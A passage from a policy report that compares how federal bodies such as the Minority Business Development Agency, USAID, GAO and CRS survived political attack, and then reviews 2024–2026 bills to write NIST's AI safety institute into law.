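| October 10, 2025 | About 24 | Layoff notices go out during the shutdown |

The March figures come from McConnell, and the IAM Union (2025), the federation's parent union, reported the return of the 35. The federation puts the original staff at about 40, not 49, so it's unclear how many people left during the two months of leave. In October an official said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Administration Lays Off Last of Minority Business Development Agency* that the notices had gone to everyone still at the agency. If so, the agency had lost about a third of its restored staff in five months, even though an injunction was in force.

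After the department withdrew the notices in November, McConnell reminded the administration that it is "never acceptable to violate a court order", but took no further action because the dispute was over.

Although the staff returned, the May injunction restored contracts and business center awards only in the 21 states that had sued.

Congress then funded the agency for another year. The House Appropriations Committee lists $50 million for it in fiscal 2026, down from $68.25 million the year before. Trump had again proposed eliminating it. A summary by the committee's Democrats implies that he requested only about $7 million, presumably to close it, while the House had proposed about $16 million.

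Trump signed the spending law on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House budget office then made about $26.9 million available immediately and the other $23.1 million only from July 1, three months before the end of the fiscal year, according to OpenOMB's *Minority Business Development*. Spreading money over the year is normal, but a small staff that receives nearly half its budget so late may struggle to award it all in time.

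The agency has survived so far, with less money, and at last count with about half of its former staff.

### The US Agency for International Development

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) also began with a president's order and got its statute decades later. In 1961 Congress passed the Foreign Assistance Act, which gave the president most of the authority over aid, and President Kennedy ordered the creation of an agency to exercise that authority.

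USAID's statute came from an attempt to shrink the foreign policy bureaucracy. In 1998 Congress abolished two agencies that handled arms control and public information abroad, and moved their work into the State Department. The same law gave President Clinton one chance to abolish USAID through a reorganization plan. He kept it, so the law's provision that "there is within the Executive branch of Government" an agency of that name took effect.

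In January 2025 USAID had more than 10,000 workers, most of them overseas. On January 20 Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Two weeks later the administration closed the agency's headquarters to its staff, and by the end of February it had put most of them on leave or begun to dismiss them. On March 10 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was canceling 83% of the agency's programs. Later that month the administration told Congress it would eliminate every position not required by statute. The State Department took over the remaining programs on July 1.

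Congress never voted to abolish the agency, but that July it canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid in the same act that took back the money for public broadcasting.

### Why only one of them came back

Both agencies began under a president's order and were later codified. Both lost nearly all their working staff within weeks, but only the smaller one reopened. Several things could explain the difference.

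The 2021 act gave the Minority Business Development Agency its own programs, so McConnell could compare those duties with an office that had no working staff. But the 1998 provision provides that USAID exists and gives it little to do, since most of the authority over aid belongs to the president, who can delegate it. A judge could have ordered the government to keep an agency called USAID, but would have had more difficulty showing that a particular aid program had to stay there.

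Weak statutory wording cannot fully explain USAID's dismantling, because the agency had some other legal protection. Annual spending laws required the administration to consult Congress before reorganizing or shrinking it. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal district court in Maryland found that Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling USAID. His order did not restore the agency's programs, and an appeals court suspended the order ten days later.

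It also mattered who could sue. The business agency gave grants and services to states and to organizations within them, and the First Circuit agreed that losing these harmed the states. Most of the people who relied on USAID lived abroad. Its employees and contractors sued, but with less success than the states. In February, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington let the administration put staff on leave, partly because he thought their claims probably belonged in the civil service system. Contractors won an order requiring payment for work they had already done, but it could not reopen the agency.

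The administration moved quickly in both cases, but two months of disruption did far more damage to USAID than to the business agency. The business agency's employees were still on the payroll when the injunction came, and 35 of them could return to the same building a week later. Many USAID employees were on paid leave too, so a judge could have ordered them back as well. But by then the government had canceled thousands of contracts, and aid groups around the world had laid off the people who ran the programs. Even after a complete victory in court, the returning staff would have had to rebuild much of the agency.

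Two cases are not enough to separate these causes, because the agencies differed on nearly all of them at once. The agencies also differed in size, support in Congress, and connection to foreign affairs, where courts tend to defer to presidents. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often codification works. They are enough to establish that a statute is not sufficient to protect a body that began by executive action, and that a body with a statute can come back after losing its whole staff.

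The business agency's history is probably better evidence than the comparison with USAID. In 2017 it had no statute and did not need one, because Trump asked Congress to close it and Congress refused. In 2025 he did not wait for Congress. Without the 2021 act, the whole agency would have been one of the "non-statutory components" he ordered the department to eliminate. The states could still have pointed to the money Congress had set aside for it, but they could not have argued that the law required its programs. Codification seems to have become much more important to the agency once a president no longer left the decision to Congress.

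The same kind of law might do less to protect an expert body that gives no grants, because fewer people could show a court what they had lost.

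## Why the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service have lasted

GAO and CRS give no grants either, yet both have lasted for more than a century. They work for Congress, as OTA did. In 1995, a new Republican majority sought savings in Congress's own budget. It closed OTA, cut GAO by about a quarter over two years, and left CRS's funding almost unchanged. All three had a statute behind them, so a statute cannot explain the difference.

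### What set OTA apart

The Congressional Budget Office is a useful fourth case because it also works for Congress and was close to OTA in age and size. The staff and budget figures in the table are approximate.

| | GAO | CRS | OTA | Congressional Budget Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1921 | 1914 | 1972 | 1974 |
| Staff in 1995 | Over 4,000 | 750 | 190 | 230 |
| Budget, fiscal 1995 | $449 million | $60 million | $21 million | $23 million |
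| Parent institution | None | Library of Congress | None | None |
| Main users | Committees | All members and committees | Committee chairs | Committees that need cost estimates |
| Outcome | Much smaller | Little changed | Closed | Little changed |

Age and size explain little about why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and kept the others. The Congressional Budget Office was two years younger than OTA and only slightly larger, yet it survived. Congress also saved far more by cutting GAO's budget than by closing OTA. In the first year of cuts alone, GAO lost about $75 million, more than three times OTA's entire budget.

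An expert body can last without a parent institution, as GAO and the Congressional Budget Office have. Sharing the Library of Congress's buildings and administration may have helped CRS, but one case isn't enough to tell.

The agencies' legal duties fit their fates better. No bill or contract had to wait for an OTA assessment. Congress's budget process, by contrast, relies on the Congressional Budget Office's estimates, so closing that office would have meant finding someone else to produce them. GAO audits the government's financial statements and hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts. A timely protest normally puts the contract on hold while GAO decides.

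CRS has few duties of this kind, but it has far more users. In recent years it has handled roughly 70,000 congressional requests a year, from quick questions about a program to long legal analyses. That is about 2.5 a week for each of the 535 members, so nearly every office on Capitol Hill would notice within days if CRS closed.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published only about 33 documents a year, and junior members of Congress had little say in what it studied. Scientists and committee staff missed it after it closed, but most members could work as they had before.

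A body that serves Congress therefore seems safest when many members use it constantly or when others cannot do their work without it. Four bodies are too few to prove this, and some conservatives considered OTA biased, which may also have hurt it. But the comparison suggests that age, size and having a statute do not explain well why some bodies last.

### How Congress built GAO

The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 set up GAO to audit executive branch spending for Congress. It also set up the Bureau of the Budget, the forerunner of OMB, to prepare the budget for the president.

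President Wilson vetoed an earlier version in 1920 because it let Congress remove the comptroller general by a resolution that would never go to the president. The 1921 act requires a joint resolution, which the president can sign or veto. The grounds for removal, listed in FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 703*, include disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, and Congress must first offer a hearing. Congress can also impeach a comptroller general, but the statute gives the president no power to fire one.

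The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, serves a single 15-year term, which is meant to outlast any president. Eight people have held the job since 1921, not counting acting heads, while 18 have served as president.

When the comptroller general's post falls vacant, someone from inside GAO takes over. The law requires the comptroller general to designate a GAO officer or employee to act if the top two posts are empty. The Vacancies Act, which lets presidents pick temporary heads for many agencies, excludes GAO by name. An acting comptroller general also has no time limit, so the Senate can reject a nominee without leaving GAO leaderless.

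GAO has had its own personnel system since 1980, so the executive branch's layoff orders of 2025 did not apply to its staff. The comptroller general appoints the members of a separate board that hears employees' appeals. They serve nonrenewable five-year terms, according to the U.S. Code. This arrangement keeps the White House out of personnel decisions, but it also gives the comptroller general a good deal of power over the staff.

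GAO survived an early attempt to reduce its powers. The first comptroller general, John McCarl, had blocked some New Deal spending, and when his term ended in 1936, President Franklin Roosevelt left the post vacant for almost three years. In 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to move GAO's control over accounts to the Treasury and replace the comptroller general with an auditor who would check spending only after it occurred. The House rejected the reorganization bill in 1938, and the version that passed a year later exempted GAO from the president's new power to reorganize agencies.

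The statute gave Roosevelt's opponents something to defend, but Congress still had to defend it.

### CRS began with a line in a spending bill

CRS started with much weaker legal backing. In 1914 Congress put $25,000 into a spending bill so the Library of Congress could hire people to prepare indexes and digests of laws for members. The librarian, Herbert Putnam, set up a Legislative Reference Service by administrative order. For its first 32 years, the service depended on an annual appropriation and the librarian's decision to keep it, a position close to that of the AI center at NIST today.

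Congress made what is now the Congressional Research Service (CRS) permanent in 1946. In 1970 it renamed the service and gave it a much larger job, including policy analysis for committees, and the staff more than doubled within a decade. CRS is therefore another body that Congress codified after it had begun. This went smoothly, probably because members had been using the service for decades and no president had much reason to object.

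The 1970 act requires the librarian to give CRS "complete research independence and the maximum practicable administrative independence." But the librarian appoints the CRS director, after consulting a joint committee of Congress, and the agency's budget request needs the librarian's approval. CRS's independence therefore depends partly on who runs the Library.

CRS also depends on Congress, whose members both use its work and fund it. In 2012 CRS withdrew an economist's report that had found little connection between top tax rates and economic growth, after Senate Republicans complained about its methods and wording. It reissued the report a few months later. CRS avoids recommending policies, which helps it serve both parties, but an expert body that has to keep every member satisfied may become too cautious.

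### Surviving at a smaller size

GAO has lasted through severe staff cuts. Just after the Second World War it had more than 14,000 employees, many of them clerks who checked individual payment vouchers. It later left most of that checking to the agencies and turned to broader audits, and by 1970 it had fewer than 5,000.

The cuts of the 1990s were harder to plan for. GAO shrank by nearly 40%, from about 5,300 employees in fiscal 1992 to about 3,300 by the late 1990s. It closed field offices and hired almost nobody for several years, so in addition to losing existing staff, it missed out on much of a generation of junior auditors. CRS shrank more slowly, from over 800 employees in the early 1990s to about 600 in recent years.

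Neither body's statute set a minimum number of staff, and nothing in the law prevented Congress from making deeper cuts. GAO counts as a survivor even though it lost about ten times as many jobs as OTA, which lost fewer than 200 when it closed.

The House again tried to cut GAO's budget in 2025. Its spending bill for fiscal 2026 would have given GAO about $415 million, roughly half of the $812 million it had received the year before. The Senate's version kept its funding flat, as did the law Congress passed on November 12. The cut failed even though Republicans controlled both houses and GAO was in the middle of disputes with the administration over withheld funds.

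The Senate did not rescue OTA in this way in 1995. GAO's better result in 2025 fits the idea that a body is safer when many members of Congress rely on it, but the reason may just be that enough senators wanted an independent check on the president that year.

### The fight over the Library of Congress

On May 8, 2025, the White House fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, by email. She had about a year left in her ten-year term. The president appoints the librarian with the Senate's approval, and the law that sets the term does not limit the president's power to remove the librarian.

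Trump then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian. Library officials doubted that the president had the power to do this and continued to work under Robert Newlen, Hayden's deputy. Members of Congress also had a practical reason to worry, because CRS keeps their requests confidential and a senior Justice Department official in charge of the Library of Congress could have tried to find out what they were asking about.

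The main lawsuit concerned the Copyright Office, another part of the Library, rather than CRS. Two days after Hayden's dismissal, the White House fired the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. She argued that only a lawfully appointed librarian could dismiss her and that Blanche was not one. The administration replied that the Library carries out executive functions, such as registering copyrights, so the president could fill the librarian's post under the Vacancies Act.

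A district judge refused to reinstate Perlmutter while her case proceeded. In September 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let her return during her appeal because it thought Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful. The administration asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and in January 2026 the justices deferred that request pending their decisions in two other cases about the president's removal power, including *Slaughter*.

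CRS kept its statute, funding and staff throughout the dispute, but the episode exposed a weakness in having a parent institution. A president who could choose an acting librarian would gain influence over the person who appoints the CRS director, without Congress amending the 1970 act.

### Which branch does GAO belong to?

Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended on December 29, 2025. He had designated GAO's chief operating officer, Orice Williams Brown, as acting head. Brown, who has worked at GAO for more than 30 years (GAO, 2026), took over the next day. The handover went as the law provides, and the White House had no chance to name an acting head itself, which it had tried to do at the Library of Congress.

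One federal law counts GAO as an "independent establishment" and therefore as an "executive agency" for many personnel rules. But the definition names GAO separately from establishments in the executive branch, which suggests that Congress knew it was making an exception. The law therefore gives only a little support to people who argue that GAO belongs to the executive branch because the president appoints its head.

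In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement in which the comptroller general calculated automatic spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court objected that Congress had given executive power to someone it could remove. It treated the comptroller general as an officer under Congress's control, even though the president appoints that officer.

Whether GAO belongs to Congress or the executive matters more after *Slaughter*. A president could claim the right to fire GAO's head without cause if it were part of the executive, but the ruling gives no obvious basis for doing so if it belongs to Congress.

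In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency asked to send a team into GAO, and GAO refused, saying it works for Congress. The administration has also relied on GAO's place in the legislative branch. When GAO found that the administration had withheld money illegally, officials dismissed the findings, arguing that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive. They could not easily make that argument and also claim that GAO belongs to the president.

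A president does not need to win this dispute to gain influence over GAO, because the law already lets the president nominate its head.

### Skipping the commission

Congress passed a law in 1980 to give itself a larger role in choosing the comptroller general. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee heads from both parties must recommend at least three people to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how this worked over the three decades after the law passed.

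In the first search, in 1981, the commission agreed on eight names, and President Reagan chose one of them, Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher left in 1996, the two parties could not agree and sent President Clinton separate lists. Clinton had his own list and chose David Walker, the only person on all three. Walker resigned in 2008. The commission interviewed about 20 people over two years before the parties again sent separate lists, and President Obama chose Dodaro.

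The commission never met in 2026. On the afternoon of November 11, about a week after Republicans lost control of both houses in the midterm elections, Republican staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices for names by 8 o'clock the next morning. Rand Paul, the committee's chairman, said Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and pointed out that the parties had sent separate lists the last time.

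Paul was right about the lists, but in earlier searches they followed months of interviews and deliberation. *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Dodaro and Walker argued in a joint article that the commission's work was required by law.

On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management. The 1980 law requires the commission to recommend candidates, but it does not clearly forbid the president from choosing someone else, and the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate. It is also hard to see who could have sued to make the commission meet.

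### Ueland's nomination

Ueland works for Russell Vought, the budget director, who has said that GAO "shouldn't exist". The Office of Management and Budget and GAO have fought repeatedly over withheld funds, including the $810 million pocket rescission that GAO found illegal in September. Only the comptroller general can sue to make the executive release money under the Impoundment Control Act, so as comptroller general, Ueland would have had to decide whether to take a former boss to court.

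In 1966 President Johnson appointed Elmer Staats, then deputy director of the Bureau of the Budget, to head the GAO. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) calls the choice of a top OMB official for the post unprecedented, but Staats's appointment is a close precedent. Staats served the full 15-year term, and in 1975 he sued President Ford's budget director over housing money that the administration was withholding. The administration released the money before the court ruled.

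Staats's example is probably the best argument for giving Ueland a chance. A person who cannot be reappointed or easily fired has little reason to stay loyal to an old employer. Ueland had also worked in Congress for a long time, as chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and staff director for Republicans on the Senate Budget Committee. At the hearing on November 19, he promised to oversee the administration and said, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse 2026).

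But Staats had been a career official under presidents of both parties, while Ueland had spent decades working for Republicans and was still helping to run the administration that GAO was investigating. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Ueland, when asked about enforcing the Impoundment Control Act, repeated Trump's opposition to it. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that a party that came to see GAO's leadership as partisan could easily dismiss even GAO's strongest evidence.

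The committee approved the nomination on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. The more serious obstacle was Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina. He had announced after the hearing that he would not let the Senate confirm Ueland in a single vote with a group of other nominees. Republican leaders then dropped Ueland from the group.

Tillis has said he objects to the process rather than to Ueland, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). On December 4 he called the attempt to speed the nomination through a "tactical nuclear weapon" because of the damage he thought it would do to Senate norms. John Curtis of Utah, another Republican with doubts, decided to support Ueland after receiving assurances about GAO's independence.

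As of December 4, the nomination remained pending but was in trouble. Republican leaders could still schedule a separate vote despite the hold, but that would use some of the little time they have left. Talking Points Memo's *Tillis Knifes Controversial Trump Nominee for GAO* (2026) points out that in a separate vote Ueland would also lose the protection of a package that senators must accept or reject as a whole. If the Senate does not act before the session ends, the nomination normally goes back to the president.

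Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, who will then lead the committee, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). Brown can stay in charge until the Senate confirms someone.

The 1980 law did not stop the nomination, but other parts of GAO's design helped. The Senate had to approve the nominee, and a GAO official could run the agency in the meantime. Much also depended on luck that may not recur. The election had left Republicans short of time, and Tillis had less to fear from opposing Trump because he was not running again.

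### A change of control

If the Senate had confirmed Ueland, GAO would still have had its statute, its $812 million and its staff, so the survival studies would have recorded no change. But the new comptroller general could have stopped issuing legal decisions on withheld money, declined to sue, or moved auditors away from subjects that embarrassed the White House.

Such a change could be hard to detect from outside. GAO takes most of its work from committee requests and legal mandates, so a new comptroller general could not simply cancel it, but would still decide how many people to assign to an audit, whom to promote and how strongly to word the conclusions. If a report on an agency's spending took two years instead of one, it might be impossible to prove that the delay was deliberate.

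The features that protect GAO would also protect a partisan comptroller general. Ueland's term would have run until late 2041, into the fifth presidential term counting the current one. To remove Ueland by joint resolution, a Democratic Congress would have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. GAO's separate personnel rules would have kept a future White House out of the agency, but they would not have stopped Ueland from reorganizing it.

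A long term therefore preserves whatever independence an appointee starts with but doesn't make the body independent, so each appointment is unusually important. A president can more easily install a loyalist when the director serves at the president's pleasure, but the next president can then remove that loyalist.

Political control is a different danger from closure, and it may be greater for an expert body that is hard to close. A president with no use for a weak office can leave it without money or staff. That is harder to do to GAO, which has many users and legal duties. Its reports also carry weight with both parties, which makes control of it more valuable. That might explain why some officials who think GAO should not exist were willing to have a colleague run it.

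### The critics' case

Some criticism of GAO is unrelated to weakening oversight. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, argues that the financial return on GAO's work has declined. Its paper *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* cites GAO's estimate that agencies and Congress could gain $106 billion to $208 billion by carrying out GAO's outstanding recommendations. GAO did not provide a full list of the recommendations behind the estimate, so Congress could not simply work through them.

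The foundation also complains of delay. In 2024 Congress told GAO to start a pilot project to add timeframes to new recommendations, and GAO expected to begin it sometime in 2026. The complaint is fair, since GAO often criticizes others for missing deadlines.

Paul's criticism was milder. He agreed that GAO does a good job and is objective, but said waste and fraud had grown worse during Dodaro's time there. He blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations, so his criticism seems to apply more to Congress than to the comptroller general. Dodaro said GAO's work during his tenure had saved taxpayers more than $1.2 trillion.

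The most serious accusation is that GAO favors Democrats. Vought has written that GAO's legal findings depend on which party holds the White House. Republicans often contrast its January 2020 finding that President Trump had illegally withheld military aid from Ukraine with its 2021 finding that President Biden had not broken the same law by pausing money for the border wall.

GAO explained that the Impoundment Control Act allows delays that come from carrying out a program properly, such as those for environmental reviews, but not delays that come from disagreeing with the program. The distinction is reasonable, though an administration can usually find some practical reason for a delay, and Biden had openly opposed the wall. Two cases can't establish bias in either direction, but they show why both parties need to trust whoever makes the judgment. A search run by both parties would have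 answered Vought's complaint better than the choice of his deputy.

### Letting Congress choose

Members of both parties in the House have proposed the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, which would end the president's role in choosing the heads of GAO and the Library of Congress and leave the choice to Congress. The speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate already appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office for a four-year term, and either house can remove the director by resolution.

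The change would prevent a president from nominating a White House official to run GAO, and the head of the Library of Congress, which houses CRS, would no longer owe the job to the president. But if one party held both houses, its leaders could still appoint an ally unless the law gave the minority a real say. Even then, the minority would need a way to enforce the rule, which it lacked when Republican leaders bypassed the 1980 commission.

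Letting Congress appoint the comptroller general would also make GAO's right to sue over withheld money harder to defend. That right is already open to challenge because Congress can remove the comptroller general. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials whom Congress appoints cannot bring lawsuits to enforce federal law, because that is an executive power. GAO has rarely used its right to sue, so Congress might accept losing it in exchange for a more independent auditor. Congress would then need to give someone else the right to sue, or depend on states and grantees to bring the cases.

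## The bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law

GAO and CRS work for Congress, under statutes that members have defended for decades. The AI center at NIST works for the commerce secretary, and no statute establishes it. Members of both parties have been trying to establish it in law since 2024. All of their bills would require the center to exist, but most would leave a hostile secretary plenty of room to hollow it out.

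### Created by a secretary, not by an order

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute as a new office inside NIST to do much of the work that Executive Order 14110 had given the commerce secretary, such as writing guidelines for testing AI models. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute two days later. The order does not mention an AI safety institute, although press accounts often trace the institute to it. The department encouraged this reading by beginning the headline of its announcement with "At the Direction of President Biden."

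President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Because the order had not created the institute, the institute lost some of its assignments but kept its legal basis. It still rested on the secretary's general power to organize the department and on a law from the end of Trump's first term. That law directs NIST to work on AI measurement and to maintain a framework for managing AI risks, but it does not name an institute.

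The institute survived partly because of its legal form and partly because the administration chose to keep it. On January 23 Trump ordered officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. The administration could easily have closed the institute then, but instead it changed the institute's purpose.

### The same office under a new name

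Lutnick announced the change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept much of the institute's work, including testing models under voluntary agreements like those the institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Lutnick added the job of assessing foreign AI systems and told the center to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. In September 2025, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

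The center's role grew in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of large-scale cyberattacks. The CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI* describes an agreement under which the government tests models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center also updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute's budget did not grow to match. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and again for fiscal 2026. An industry group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global* complained that the British equivalent has ten times the staff and funding. If that is right, matching Britain's funding would cost about $100 million a year, and a House draft a few months later contained the same figure.

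### Two bills in 2024

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the first bill, S. 4178, in April 2024. Four of its nine sponsors were Republicans. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House bill, H.R. 9497. The table compares the two bills. It draws on the committee version of Cantwell's bill (U.S. Senate, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024) and the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, a clause-by-clause analysis by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

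| | S. 4178 (Senate) | H.R. 9497 (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must establish it | The director of NIST | The under secretary of commerce for standards and technology |
| Deadline | 90 days | None |
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Leader | Not specified | The under secretary or someone the under secretary picks |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, security and safety, and develop voluntary standards |
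| Special expert hires | Up to 30, until the end of 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Money authorized | None | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Regular reports | Yearly, on what a consortium of outside groups contributed | Yearly from 2026, on the center's budget and goals |
| End date | None for the institute | Six years after enactment |

The first row looks like a disagreement but isn't, because NIST's director and the under secretary are the same person.

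On hiring, the Senate clause amends an existing power that lets NIST hire a few "critical technical experts" on special terms, including higher pay, and raises the limit from 15 to 30. Those 30 places would have belonged to NIST as a whole, not to the AI Safety Institute, and NIST could still have hired ordinary employees in the usual way. The Future of Life Institute misread 30 as the size of the whole staff and called it "extremely restrictive".

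The committee had pared down Cantwell's bill. Her original text gave NIST a year to set up the institute and required a director who reported to the under secretary and had the power to hire staff and sign contracts. The committee shortened the deadline to 90 days, dropped the director, cut the list of functions, and added limits on cooperation with China.

### How much the 2024 bills would have required

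Under either bill, a secretary who closed the institute outright would have broken the law. The bills' requirements for what work the institute had to do were much weaker.

The Senate bill listed seven functions for the institute, including assessing AI systems with information that companies chose to provide, supporting red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its flaws), sharing best practices and coordinating with allies. None came with a date or a quantity, so a judge who can order only discrete actions would have had little to enforce.

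The duties with deadlines mostly concerned a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST's director had to form it within 180 days, consult it at least every quarter, and send two congressional committees a yearly report on its members' contributions. A hostile director could have met all of the institute's recurring deadlines by holding four meetings and writing one report each year. But the consortium might have provided a plaintiff, because its members would have had a stated role under the law and could have complained if the meetings stopped.

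The strongest language on dangerous capabilities was in a separate part of the bill. It would have required NIST and the Energy Department to set up a testing program that gave priority to security vulnerabilities, including offensive hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The program would have been outside the institute and ended after seven years, and the agencies could have met the requirement with an existing program. A secretary could therefore have complied with that part of the law while the institute did very little.

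Obernolte's bill would have had the center conduct evaluations itself, including red-teaming, rather than only support them. The bill also required a yearly report on the center's budget for the current and previous years, so the committees would at least have noticed if a secretary was underfunding it. But it set no minimum number of evaluations either, and the section would have lapsed after six years.

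Neither bill would have secured any money. The House bill only authorized $10 million, though the Future of Life Institute thought this gave "some security" of funding for the first year. The sum was no more than Congress was already setting aside, and it covered a fiscal year that was nearly a quarter over when the bills failed.

The Senate bill required that the body "shall be known as" the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, so had it passed, Lutnick could not officially have renamed the institute in 2025 without another law. He might still have used a second name in public, as Trump did later that year with the "Department of War", whose legal name is still the Department of Defense. But fixing the name in law would not have protected the institute's work, and it might have annoyed an administration that disliked the word "safety".

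### Left out of the defense bill

Both bills got through committee with little trouble, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee approved Cantwell's by voice vote, according to MeriTalk, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's in September.

Supporters then hoped to attach the institute to the annual defense bill, one of the few large bills that Congress reliably passes. There was a good precedent, since the law that Obernolte wanted to amend, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, had passed as part of a defense bill.

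In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked Congress to authorize the institute by the end of the year. They argued that other countries were building similar institutes and that the United States could lose its lead in setting AI standards. The companies also had practical reasons to support authorization. Voluntary testing by one federal office is easier for them than following different rules in every state, and a company may hesitate to share an unreleased model with an office that could close after an election.

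The opposition came mostly from Republicans who saw the institute as a first step toward regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, had argued that Washington should regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had also warned against new laws and agencies that might slow the industry. Both bills denied the institute any new enforcement power, so the opponents' fear was about what a later Congress might add. That fear had some basis, since the 2026 House draft proposed adding enforcement power.

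The bills probably failed because of the election. Trump won in November on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Republicans were about to control both houses. They had little reason to make a Biden-era office permanent a few weeks before they could decide its future themselves. The two bills also differed on the name, funding and end date, and negotiators had almost no time to reconcile them.

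The final defense bill, released on December 7, included neither AI bill. The Senate passed it on December 18, the same day Cantwell formally reported her committee's bill to the full Senate. Both AI bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

### The Senate tries again

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a new version, S. 3952, on February 26, 2026, with two of their earlier cosponsors. *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (Axios, 2026) reported that the bill would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry. In *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the sponsors presented the bill as a way to win the global race to develop AI.

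The core of the bill barely changed between 2024 and 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) gives NIST's director 90 days to establish the center and repeats the 2024 mission word for word, but uses Lutnick's name for the body. As in 2024, it would extend NIST's power to hire technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary.

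But the list of functions grew from seven to 17. Some of the additions fit the center's present work, such as examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. Others have little to do with testing AI models. The center would draw up a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, look for weak points in the supply of computer chips, and examine how the government could use AI against fraud.

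A longer list of functions leaves a president less "non-statutory" work to cut, but it can also hurt a small body. With $10 million and 17 functions, the center would have an average of about $590,000 for each. A director who wanted to avoid testing AI models could assign most of the staff to work on occupations and supply chains and still comply with the law.

Two of the new items are specific enough for a court to enforce. The center would have to meet with agencies and companies twice a year, and, as in 2024, meetings are the bill's firmest requirement. It would also have to provide a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents that involve AI.

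### A much bigger job for the center

In the House, Obernolte began with a far more ambitious discussion draft, which he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times its current funding.

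The draft would also give the center a role in mandatory oversight of AI developers. Large developers would have to hire outside auditors to check their safety practices twice a year. Roll Call reported that the center would license the auditors and receive their results, and that developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. Under the 2024 bills, by contrast, companies would not have had to work with the institute.

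A licensing role would probably protect the center better than any clause establishing it. Auditors could not work without its approval, and developers could not comply without auditors, so closing it would cause immediate trouble for the largest companies in the industry. Regulators also tended to outlast other agencies in both the American and British survival studies. However, opponents of the regulation would target the center, and it could lose some of the trust that makes companies willing to show it unreleased models.

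The draft combined the center with a much more contentious measure, which would block many state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A member who supported the center but wanted states to keep regulating AI would have had to choose between the two.

In July Obernolte moved the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes the bill as drawn from the broader draft. It is numbered H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

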